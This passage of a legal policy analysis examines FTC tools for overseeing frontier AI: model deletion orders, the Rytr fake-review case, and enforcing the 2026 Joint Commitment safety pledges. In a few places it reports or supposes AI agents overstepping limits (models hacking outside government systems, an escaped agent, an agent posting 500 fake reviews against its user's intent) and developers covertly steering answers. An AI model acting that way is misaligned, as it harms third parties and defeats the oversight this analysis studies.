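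Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that grouped pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC (2021), the company switched on face recognition automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not turn it off. Everalbum also said it would delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them until at least October 2019. It combined users' photos with public datasets to train a face recognition system for the app and for business customers.

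The final order, in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had left the service and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' photos. The company had to report on its compliance after a year. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* notes that the FTC agreed to publish the report after a privacy group asked.

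In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The company had allegedly collected children's information in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires a parent's consent. The settlement required WW to destroy models built with that information, in almost the same wording as the Everalbum order. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because the case rested on the children's privacy law as well as Section 5.

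Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Facebook and YouTube keep algorithms built with illegally obtained data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) counted at least nine more settlements with deletion terms since Cambridge Analytica, as of early 2025.

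The biggest companies have mostly kept their models. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of illegally keeping recordings of children talking to Alexa, its voice assistant, and using them to train its voice recognition. The order barred Amazon from any future training on the recordings it had to delete, but let it keep its existing models. Ring, which Amazon owns, did have to destroy models built from customers' videos, but the order made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible", and a frontier developer would surely ask for the same exception.

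### Rite Aid's five-year ban

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. It hired two companies to help build a database of people it suspected of crimes in its stores. The database held tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry shots from security cameras or employees' phones. When the system matched a customer to someone in the database, it alerted the staff.

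The system produced thousands of false matches, according to the FTC's December 2023 complaint. It sometimes matched customers to people whom Rite Aid had added to the database because of incidents thousands of miles away, and it flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They accused some, in front of friends or family, of shoplifting. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mostly white ones.

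The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask either vendor for test results. It also alleged that the company did not count false matches and discouraged employees from telling customers about the technology.

The face recognition claim was an unfairness claim, so the FTC did not need to show that Rite Aid had lied about the system. The claim is a useful precedent for AI safety because its core allegation was that a company deployed an AI system without checking whether it would hurt people. However, the case involved easily described injuries to actual customers, and Rite Aid was in a weak position to fight. It had gone into bankruptcy two months earlier, and the FTC was also accusing it of violating a 2010 data security order.

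The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or online. Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy the customer images and any model derived from them, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. It had 60 days to identify everyone other than government bodies who had received the images or models, and to tell them to delete their copies. It then had to send any replies to the FTC.

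A company's sworn statement that it deleted a model is better than a promise, but an employee can copy the model's files in minutes. Unless the FTC inspects the company's servers or someone inside reports a hidden copy, it has to rely on the threat of a perjury charge.

The order also sets conditions for using face recognition after the ban ends. The same conditions apply immediately to other biometric security systems, such as one that identifies people by their voices. Rite Aid must:

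- write an assessment of the risks to customers, which covers how the developer trained the system and what happens when it makes a mistake
- test the system in realistic conditions, and measure its error rate overall and for different groups of people
- repeat the assessment and the tests at least once a year
- have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's results are likely to be accurate
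- stop using the system, or never start, if it lacks that evidence or cannot promptly remove a serious risk to customers

These conditions are stricter than the ones in Facebook's privacy order, because they tell the company when it may not go ahead. They come close to a license in substance but not in who makes the decision:

| | Rite Aid's order | A license for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | One company that the FTC had accused of breaking the law | Every developer above a set threshold |
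| Who decides whether the tests are good enough | Rite Aid, though the FTC can go to court if it disagrees | The licensing agency |
| What happens while they disagree | Rite Aid can use the system until a judge stops it | The developer has to wait |
| What happens if a serious risk appears later | Rite Aid must fix it promptly or stop | The agency can suspend or revoke the license |

The evidence standard would be hard to apply to a frontier model. Rite Aid could check a face match against a customer's identity card and calculate an error rate, but no such test can show that a general-purpose model will not help with a cyberattack or escape its sandbox. A judge could require methods that the profession generally accepts, as the Rite Aid order does, but a developer might then be unable to release any model. Accepting the tests developers already run would add little to current practice.

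Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban, so the conditions for using face recognition again will probably never be tested in practice.

### Does the current Commission still order deletion?

The most recent model deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend cites are against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, two companies that sold location data. The FTC issued both on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump took office. Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported the main claims in those cases but thought parts of the relief were too broad, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

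Under Ferguson, the FTC has continued to order companies to delete data in some cases. In September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it proposed a settlement requiring a Chinese maker of toy robots to delete children's personal information it had collected illegally. But the FTC did not use model deletion in March 2026, when it had its clearest opportunity to do so.

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai used the photos to train face recognition models. The FTC began investigating in 2019 and had to go to court to make OkCupid answer a civil investigative demand. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from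 data-deletion remedies*, point out that the settlement requires no payment or deletion, and that a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney also required no deletion.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on April 7, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had received the photos twelve years earlier, so it had probably already earned most of the money it would ever make from the models.

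Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the OkCupid settlement that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". He also said that "all options are definitely on the table", as long as the remedy solves the problem. The FTC's May 2026 settlement with Kochava, another location data company, took a milder approach. Kochava must make its old location data anonymous or less sensitive unless it had proper consent, but Proskauer's summary of the terms doesn't mention deleting models. A 2024 order against a similar company, X-Mode, covered "any model, algorithm or derived data". Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* adds that the X-Mode order banned most uses of sensitive location data, while Kochava may still analyze data that it may not sell.

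The current Commission does not appear to have ordered any company to delete a model. In 2025 it also canceled an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, saying the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). The Commission could still order a company to delete a model, but a frontier developer has little reason to expect this before the Commission's leadership changes.

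### What a court would ask

When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute or regulation specifically addressed it. Companies had agreed to it in settlements or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, had not fought it, so the FTC had never had to explain exactly where its power to order deletion comes from. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner at the time, argued that the agency can order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

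If the FTC sued in federal court, it would probably ask for deletion as an injunction under Section 13(b), and the judge would weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The ruling in *AMG Capital Management* ended refunds under that section. Wilf-Townsend argues that courts can still order deletion because it involves no money and concerns future use of the model.

That seems right, but it weakens the comparison with disgorgement, which takes away past gains. To justify an injunction, the FTC would have to explain what harm the model will do if the company keeps it. This is easy for a face recognition model that depends on photos of people who never agreed to their use, and much harder for a chatbot trained on some emails that the company should not have used.

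The FTC could instead issue its own order after an administrative trial. The Supreme Court set the test for such orders in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946). The FTC had ordered a coat maker to stop using the name "Alpacuna" because it suggested that the coats contained vicuña, a rare, expensive wool. The Court said judges should accept the FTC's choice of remedy unless it has no reasonable relation to the violation. But it sent the case back for the agency to consider whether a milder remedy, such as a clarifying phrase beside the name, would be enough. A developer ordered to delete or stop using a billion-dollar model would cite this case to argue for a milder remedy.

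The first ruling on destroying a large model may come from a private lawsuit. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. A win for the newspaper would not necessarily help the FTC, because the Copyright Act expressly lets courts order the destruction of things used to make illegal copies, and the FTC Act has no similar provision.

### A frontier model with a little bad data

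The companies that have had to delete or stop using models so far mostly built them for one purpose from one main source of data, while frontier developers train on huge mixtures of sources. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its main model of 2023, on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that 40 million books contain about 4.8 trillion tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model of that size, and 1.3 billion of its training tokens come from private messages that the developer obtained by deceiving users. Those messages contain as much text as about 11,000 books but make up only 0.01% of the training data. The FTC's usual wording covers any model built "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained data, so the developer would have to destroy the whole model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule.

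If training cost $1 billion and every token contributed equally, the messages would account for $100,000 of the cost, and the order would destroy 10,000 times as much as the developer gained from its deception. But some tokens contribute more than others. A collection of real conversations with therapists might be the main reason a model is good at counseling, even if it were a tiny share of the data. Researchers have methods for estimating what a set of data adds to a model, but experts hired by the FTC and by the developer would get different answers.

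The developer might hope to go back to a copy of the model that it saved before the bad data came in. This works if it used the messages only in a late stage, such as fine-tuning the model as a counselor. It does not help if the messages were spread through the main training data. If each message thread is about 1,000 tokens long and the developer has shuffled its data thoroughly, the model will meet one about every 10 million tokens:

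10 million ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 0.0000008

The first one would therefore appear less than a millionth of the way through training, so the developer would have to restart almost from the beginning. Researchers are working on ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data without retraining, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone, and further training can sometimes bring it back.

A deletion order could also reach well beyond the original model. Developers use existing models to write and filter training data for new ones and to train smaller, cheaper versions. The new models and the smaller versions all arguably derive "in part" from the messages. If the FTC read its wording strictly, one bad dataset could force a developer to delete everything it built afterwards. If the FTC read it loosely, the developer could keep much of the benefit by training a replacement on the original model's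 answers before deleting the original.

Other companies hold copies too, including cloud providers that host the model and customers that may have adapted it for hospitals or schools. Lee argues that deletion often burdens such innocent businesses while doing little to punish the wrongdoer. The FTC could make the developer ask known recipients to delete their copies, as it did with Rite Aid. But if the developer had published the weights, anyone could have downloaded them anonymously, and the model would stay in use around the world after the developer took down its own copy.

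### Full deletion or something narrower

The best argument for deleting a model as well as its training data is that deleting the data alone may leave much of the problem unsolved. Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, so a model can leak private information even after its developer has deleted the original files. It can also infer people's health or politics from what it learned in training. A company that breaks the law to train a model wants the model more than the data, so the violation may still be profitable if the company keeps the model.

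Deletion orders also give companies a reason to keep good records of their data. Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CyberScoop in 2023 that a company that could not trace its data might have to delete more than necessary. Those records would help anyone tracking AI development by showing what went into each model.

But a remedy that destroys a billion-dollar model over $100,000 worth of data is hard to defend as stripping a company of its gains. Courts normally require disgorgement to match the profit that the wrongdoing caused. Wilf-Townsend would keep model deletion but have judges first consider how culpable the company was, how much each side and the public would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would work. For a frontier model, the FTC would have several to choose from:

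- bar the developer from using the data in any future model, as it did with Amazon
- let the developer keep the model for a limited time while it trains a replacement without the data
- require filters that stop the model from revealing private information
- take the model off the market until the developer has fixed a specific problem

Setting a deadline for a clean replacement seems best when the developer made an honest mistake. Frontier developers already replace their models often, so the extra cost could be small, although the old model would stay in use for several months. Full deletion makes more sense when a company lied to get the data and the data is what makes the model valuable, as in Everalbum's case. Taking a model off the market is the closest of the four to suspending a license, and it would let researchers keep studying the model.

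These orders don't give the FTC a good way to remove a model because it is dangerous. Under the usual theory, deletion depends on how a company got its data, so a model that could help someone build a weapon is safe from deletion if its developer trained it lawfully. Lee notes that some regulators and advocates now want to destroy models that do harm in use, much as a government might recall a defective car. The FTC's nearest case is Rite Aid, but that order covered models derived from customer images, and those models may not have included the vendors' software that made the false matches. The vendors could apparently keep selling that software to other stores.

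## The Rytr case and liability for users' misuse

To control the release of a dangerous model that its developer trained lawfully, the FTC would usually have to base its case on what users might do with the model. It would need to show that a developer is liable under Section 5 when a customer uses its model to run a scam or break into someone's computer.

Under the FTC's old "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company breaks the law if it supplies someone else with the means to deceive consumers, even if it never deals with those consumers itself. In July 2024 *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cited this theory to argue that the FTC could sue an AI lab whose product criminals foreseeably misuse. Two months later the FTC used the theory against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool, but it reversed itself in December 2025.

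### From woolen underwear to clocks

The theory began with a 1922 Supreme Court case about underwear. The Winsted Hosiery Company sold its garments to shops in cartons with labels such as "Natural Wool", although some were only 10% wool. The company argued that the trade knew what the labels really meant, so it had deceived no one it dealt with. The Court rejected this argument, and Justice Brandeis wrote that a person who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" is a wrongdoer.

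Winsted's own labels were false, but the FTC later used the theory against suppliers that had made no false statement. For decades it pursued the makers of punch boards, cardboard lottery games that shops used to sell merchandise. The boards had little use except in lotteries that the FTC considered illegal.

The theory is harder to apply to something with honest uses. In *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to another business, which led customers to believe that the clockmaker had made the clocks the business sold. Licensing a trademark is legal, but the clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

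### What Rytr sold

Rytr's website drafted 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of these was "Testimonial & Review". The user typed a few words, chose a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", and could ask for up to three versions. A subscriber could generate unlimited text of every kind for $29 a month. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

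The FTC's *Complaint* gives several examples of Rytr's output. In one, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr produced a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better and shed less. The consumer group Truth in Advertising's *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) supported the case and pointed out that customers did not have to describe any experience with the product.

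Some customers generated more reviews than innocent use could easily explain. According to the FTC, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000. One produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute throughout the month. At $29 a month, that subscriber paid less than a tenth of a cent per review.

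In September 2024, the FTC brought two counts against Rytr, alleging first that it had supplied its subscribers with the means to deceive, and second that offering the review tool was an unfair practice. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* called the first count unusual because the FTC normally brings a means and instrumentalities claim alongside a claim that someone deceived consumers. Here it accused Rytr of supplying the means without identifying a deception.

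The Commission voted 3–2 to bring the case and accept a settlement. Its announcement lists statements only from the two dissenters, Ferguson and Holyoak, so the complaint is the best guide to the majority's reasoning. According to the complaint, the review tool had little or no legitimate use because it could turn a few words into any number of detailed reviews. Its "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, which would mislead shoppers, who could not tell them from real ones, and take sales from honest businesses.

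On the same day, the Commission voted 5–0 to accept a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer. The commissioners agreed that an AI company is responsible for its claims about its own product, but disagreed about whether Rytr was responsible for what its customers might say.

The final order, which the Commission approved 3–2 in December 2024, banned Rytr from selling any service "dedicated to" generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. It required no payment. Under its terms, Rytr could still have sold a general writing assistant that wrote reviews on request. The law firm Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025) overstates the ban, describing it as covering any AI product "capable of generating" reviews. A ban that broad would have stopped Rytr from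 selling general writing tools, and the same rule would prohibit every frontier chatbot.

### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, noted that nobody had accused Rytr of making a misleading statement. The majority therefore had to rely on the means and instrumentalities theory, which he thought did not fit the facts. He argued that Rytr had not written false marketing material for others to repeat, and that its tool was not deceptive in itself, as a carton of mislabeled underwear is. The tool also had honest uses, since a customer who struggled to write about a product they had bought could ask for a draft, correct it and post an honest review.

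He added that if a possible dishonest use were enough to make a tool illegal, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law. He compared the case with *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programs. The Supreme Court held that selling the recorder was lawful because it had substantial uses that did not infringe copyright.

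Ferguson accepted that the FTC could act against the seller of a tool with no reasonable use except deception, and said he might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool had been one. He also accepted that the FTC could act when the supplier of a tool with lawful uses "knows, or has reason to know" that a customer will use it to break Section 5. Earlier in 2024, the Commission had dropped a means and instrumentalities provision from its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, after commenters warned that it would catch suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. It then proposed a version that, like Ferguson's test, required knowledge or reason to know.

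He wrote that the FTC had not shown that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that any deception had occurred. The agency had not identified any published review generated with Rytr. SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from a software industry association, likewise objected that the harms were speculative.

His last argument was about the public interest. He wrote that nobody yet understood what generative AI could do and that the Commission risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". He also thought that punishing a company for offering a tool that helps people write raised a free speech problem.

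In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits in the unfairness count. A dog owner reading a draft shampoo review that mentions shedding might remember that the shampoo had made her own dog shed more, and write a more useful review. Rytr also let users compare three versions, which suggests it did not expect them to post the text unread.

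### The reply: likely injury is enough

Both Section 5 tests cover likely harm, so the FTC does not have to wait for a victim. Ferguson's dissent acknowledged this for deception. Proof of publication would also be hard to get from Rytr, because customers copied the text and posted it elsewhere, and the complaint does not suggest that Rytr knew where it went.

The reply is convincing in the case of the heaviest users. No one could write honest reviews of 39,200 fake handbags in one month. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that several of the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used". It is not certain that those subscribers posted the reviews, though it is difficult to think of another reason for generating them.

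But the majority claimed that the tool had almost no legitimate use for anyone, and the complaint does not support that. The FTC reported that 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each, but not how many people had used the review tool in total. Rytr's revenue gives a rough idea of the size of its customer base. If all of it came from subscriptions at the highest price, $348 a year, then:

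$3.8 million ÷ $348 ≈ 10,900 subscribers

If some customers paid less, there would have been more customers, so the 630 were probably under 6% of those paying. The other subscribers may have written a few honest reviews or never opened the review tool. The FTC could also have searched the internet for some of the suspicious text before bringing the case. A handful of matches would have answered the dissenters' best point.

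The facts would have supported a more modest order. The FTC could have required Rytr to limit the number of reviews per account, make users describe their own experience first, and close accounts that were obviously producing fake reviews. Those requirements would have dealt with the 39,200 handbag reviews without affecting the dog owner.

### Why the Commission threw the case out

In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which called for an action plan. Under the resulting AI Action Plan, released in July, the FTC was to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was meant to last twenty years, but the FTC canceled it after one, on December 22. It was the first order the agency canceled under the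 plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

By then Ferguson was chairman, and only he and Meador remained on the Commission. The FTC Act lets the agency reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. The two commissioners relied on the public interest ground. They would normally have had to explain their plan to Rytr and give it thirty days to respond, but Rytr consented and waived the procedure, so nobody in the proceeding had any reason to defend the order.

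The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* turns most of the dissents into the agency's official position. It recognizes at least three situations in which a means and instrumentalities claim may be appropriate:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers
- a product or service is inherently deceptive
- a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use the product to violate Section 5

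The Commission found that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr's records showed that some customers had generated thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that those customers were using the reviews illegally. The unfairness count also failed, because the complaint did not contain enough facts to show that injury was likely and gave no evidence for discounting the tool's benefits.

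The commissioners then reasoned that an order cannot help consumers if the company broke no law, so any burden it puts on innovation is undue. That follows if the legal analysis is right, but they never estimated the burden. It was probably small, because Rytr had already withdrawn the review tool before the 2024 vote and, apart from paperwork, the order did not affect the rest of its business.

The decision is weaker evidence of what the law means than a court ruling would be. A future Commission could return to the majority's 2024 view if it explained why, although any AI developer it sued would cite the 2025 order in its defense. More immediately, the decision shows how a stopgap license built from settlements could be undone. Two commissioners can cancel a developer's consent order without a hearing if the developer wants that and the White House agrees.

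### The check-writing website

The Commission did not discuss *FTC v. Neovi*, the case that would probably help it most against an AI developer. The case concerned Qchex, a website that let users create checks and send them by email or post from 2000 to 2006. Anyone with someone else's bank details could draw a check on that person's account. Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all the checks drawn through the site.

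In one of the frauds, a man befriended a woman online and had a $4,000 Qchex check sent to her as a gift. When she said it was too much, he suggested she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend stranded in Nigeria. The check was bad, and she lost the $3,000 she had wired and paid her bank's fees.

The FTC sued Qchex, alleging unfair practices. Qchex argued that its users had committed the fraud and that there would have been no checks without their input. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, McKeown (2010) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that, by this logic, a publisher does not create books because an author has to supply the words. She held that Qchex had itself harmed consumers by creating and delivering checks it had not verified. The FTC had to prove only that the harm was a predictable result of Qchex's conduct, not that Qchex actually knew about it.

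McKeown also rejected the argument that criminals would have robbed the same people some other way. That reasoning would help the FTC against a developer who argues that a scammer could have used a competitor's model. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the trial court's order barring the owners from running a similar business unless they took specified measures to protect consumers. Like a license, the order set conditions for staying in business, but a court imposed it after six years of fraud.

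The ruling binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Like Qchex, a chatbot developer runs the system that produces the harmful item, so it is harder to compare the developer to a pencil maker. But fraud accounted for most of the money moving through Qchex. The company had received thousands of phone calls about it, and its president testified that he had expected fraud from the start. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 50 million users is a fraudster, the chatbot has 5,000 fraudulent users, but 99.99% of its users are honest, and a judge weighing harm against benefits would treat it very differently from Qchex.

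*Neovi* and the 2025 order can both be right, since the FTC could point to actual losses in *Neovi* but not in the Rytr case. Together they add another reason to base a stopgap license on unfairness. Predictable injury was enough for the unfairness claim in *Neovi*, but for a means and instrumentalities claim, the current Commission also requires that the supplier had reason to know what its customer would do.

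### Three kinds of harm

| Situation | Whose act causes the harm | What the 2025 decision does |
|---|---|---|
| A tool with one main, deceptive use | A customer's, as the seller intended or should have expected | Leaves the FTC free to sue if the tool has no legitimate use, or if the seller knew or had reason to know about the deception |
| A general model that a customer misuses | A customer's, against the developer's wishes | Protects the developer unless it knew or had reason to know about that customer |
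| An agent that does harm during its developer's own task | The developer's | Does not address it |

The first row would include a model that imitates a bank's fraud department on the phone and is sold to people who want to steal passwords. Its seller might say that banks could use it to train their staff. The 2025 order strengthens that defense, because the Commission wrote that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate, pro-consumer use. Older courts were stricter with sellers. In a 1960 case that Holyoak cites, it was enough that punch boards were "designed and used primarily" for lotteries. Even under the 2025 order, the seller's advertisements would be good evidence that it had reason to know what its customers wanted.

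Most frontier models belong in the second row, where the decision matters most. The FTC could probably still act if a developer saw that a particular customer was running an investment scam and kept serving that customer. A developer that monitors its users will know more, and so takes on more legal risk, than one that does not. The words "reason to know" limit the advantage of not monitoring, but Ferguson also wrote, near the end of the same argument, that the government must show the supplier "knew". If the Commission adopted this stricter wording, it would reward developers for not monitoring their users.

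Even with the broader wording, the theory lets the FTC make developers drop bad customers but not review a model before release. It is weakest against a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the developer usually does not know who downloads them and cannot cut off their access. It also requires the customer to be violating Section 5, as a fake investment adviser would be. By contrast, a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is not deceiving consumers in commerce.

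When an agent does harm while carrying out its developer's own task, as in the Hugging Face breach, no customer has misused it. The FTC therefore does not need the means and instrumentalities theory, and Ferguson's dissent is not an obstacle. But the Rytr order suggests that this Commission will want evidence of actual or likely injury.

The decision also leaves open what happens when an honest customer gives an agent a lawful job and the agent does something harmful on its own. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to improve her online ratings, expecting it to email past customers, but it posts 500 fake reviews instead. She did not intend to deceive anyone, so the developer could not easily blame a dishonest user. The FTC would have evidence of published fake reviews, which it lacked in Rytr, and could argue that the developer sold an agent without adequate safeguards.

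## Enforcing the safety promises of the 2026 Joint Commitment

On the same day that the five FTC commissioners split over Rytr, they voted unanimously to hold DoNotPay to its claims about its own chatbot. A developer that breaks a public safety promise therefore gives the FTC a simpler case than one whose customers misuse its model, because the agency can compare what the company said with what it did. Six companies made new promises of this kind in September 2026.

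### What the companies signed

On September 29, after a meeting at the White House, President Trump and executives of the six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google's parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

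Each company agreed to take four steps, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Put "robust internal controls" in place during training and deployment. These should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
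2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. Have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check the same controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The pledge had no deadlines and no penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball also notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

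The dates came on December 3, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Step | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 |
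| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire an auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, would have to decide whether to sue over the companies' promises. He is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting where the companies made those promises.

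### When a broken promise is deceptive

The FTC's 1983 statement on deception lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found misleading. This applies even if the company made the promise voluntarily. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's blog post about earlier White House pledges, argues that the FTC can sue over a broken promise to consumers wherever the company made it, including in a blog post or at a public event. Zweifel-Keegan takes the same view of the Joint Commitment.

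The FTC's record on earlier pledges is a reason not to expect too much from enforcement. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally for a list of risks and to publicly report the models' capabilities and limitations. The post predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce those promises. More than three years later, the agency does not appear to have brought any case over them.

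A developer might also argue that the Joint Commitment was a statement about public policy, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after the activist Marc Kasky sued it in California in 1998 over letters and press releases defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that these could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and the two sides settled.

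The signatories did mention buyers, accepting responsibility for developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". But the FTC would have a stronger case if a company repeated the promise in its own marketing. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all posted the 2023 pledges on their websites, so companies may well do the same with the new ones.

### A specific promise and a vague one

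The promise to hire an outside auditor by December 31 is specific enough for the FTC to check. If a developer hires nobody but says on its website in February that an independent auditor reviews its safety controls, it has made a false statement of fact. A reasonable customer would also take "independent external auditor" to mean someone with enough access to find problems, so a developer could mislead people by hiring a firm and showing it only policy documents.

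A missed deadline would be a weaker case. If the developer hires its auditor three weeks late and says so publicly, it has broken a promise but may not have misled anyone. The FTC would want emails showing that the company never meant to hire an auditor, or that it kept repeating the promise after giving up on it.

The claim must also matter to customers. The FTC presumes that express claims do, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the claim. The company can try to rebut the presumption, for example with a survey showing that its customers don't care about audits. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never heard of the Joint Commitment. A hospital choosing an agent to handle patient records is a much better example for the FTC, because the hospital would probably ask whether anyone outside the company had checked the controls, and might pay more if someone had.

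The promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce. There is no agreed measure of robustness, so a developer with a few tests and a monitoring team could use the word sincerely. A judge might even dismiss the claim as ordinary boasting. But the FTC judges a claim by its overall impression on consumers, so vague wording would not excuse a company that had almost no controls, or knew that its controls did not work.

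That kind of evidence could exist. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those events came before the pledge, so they cannot show that OpenAI broke it, but similar emails from 2027 would be much more damaging.

The companies promised controls meant to prevent hacking, though a customer might also read the pledge as a guarantee that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single escaped agent would not prove that a company lacked those controls. On October 2, three days after signing, OpenAI disclosed that it had hacked a second Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The FTC would need to find out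 when the hack took place and which controls were running at the time.

The current FTC has shown it is willing to find a fairly precise promise in general marketing. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI developers that secretly steer their models' answers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, summarizes the FTC's theory that companies market AI as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible, and undisclosed steering deceives them. If "helpful" implies accuracy, then "robust" controls ought to imply that somebody has tested them. Fentonmiller objects that the FTC did not identify one deceived consumer, and a developer accused of exaggerating its controls would raise the same objection.

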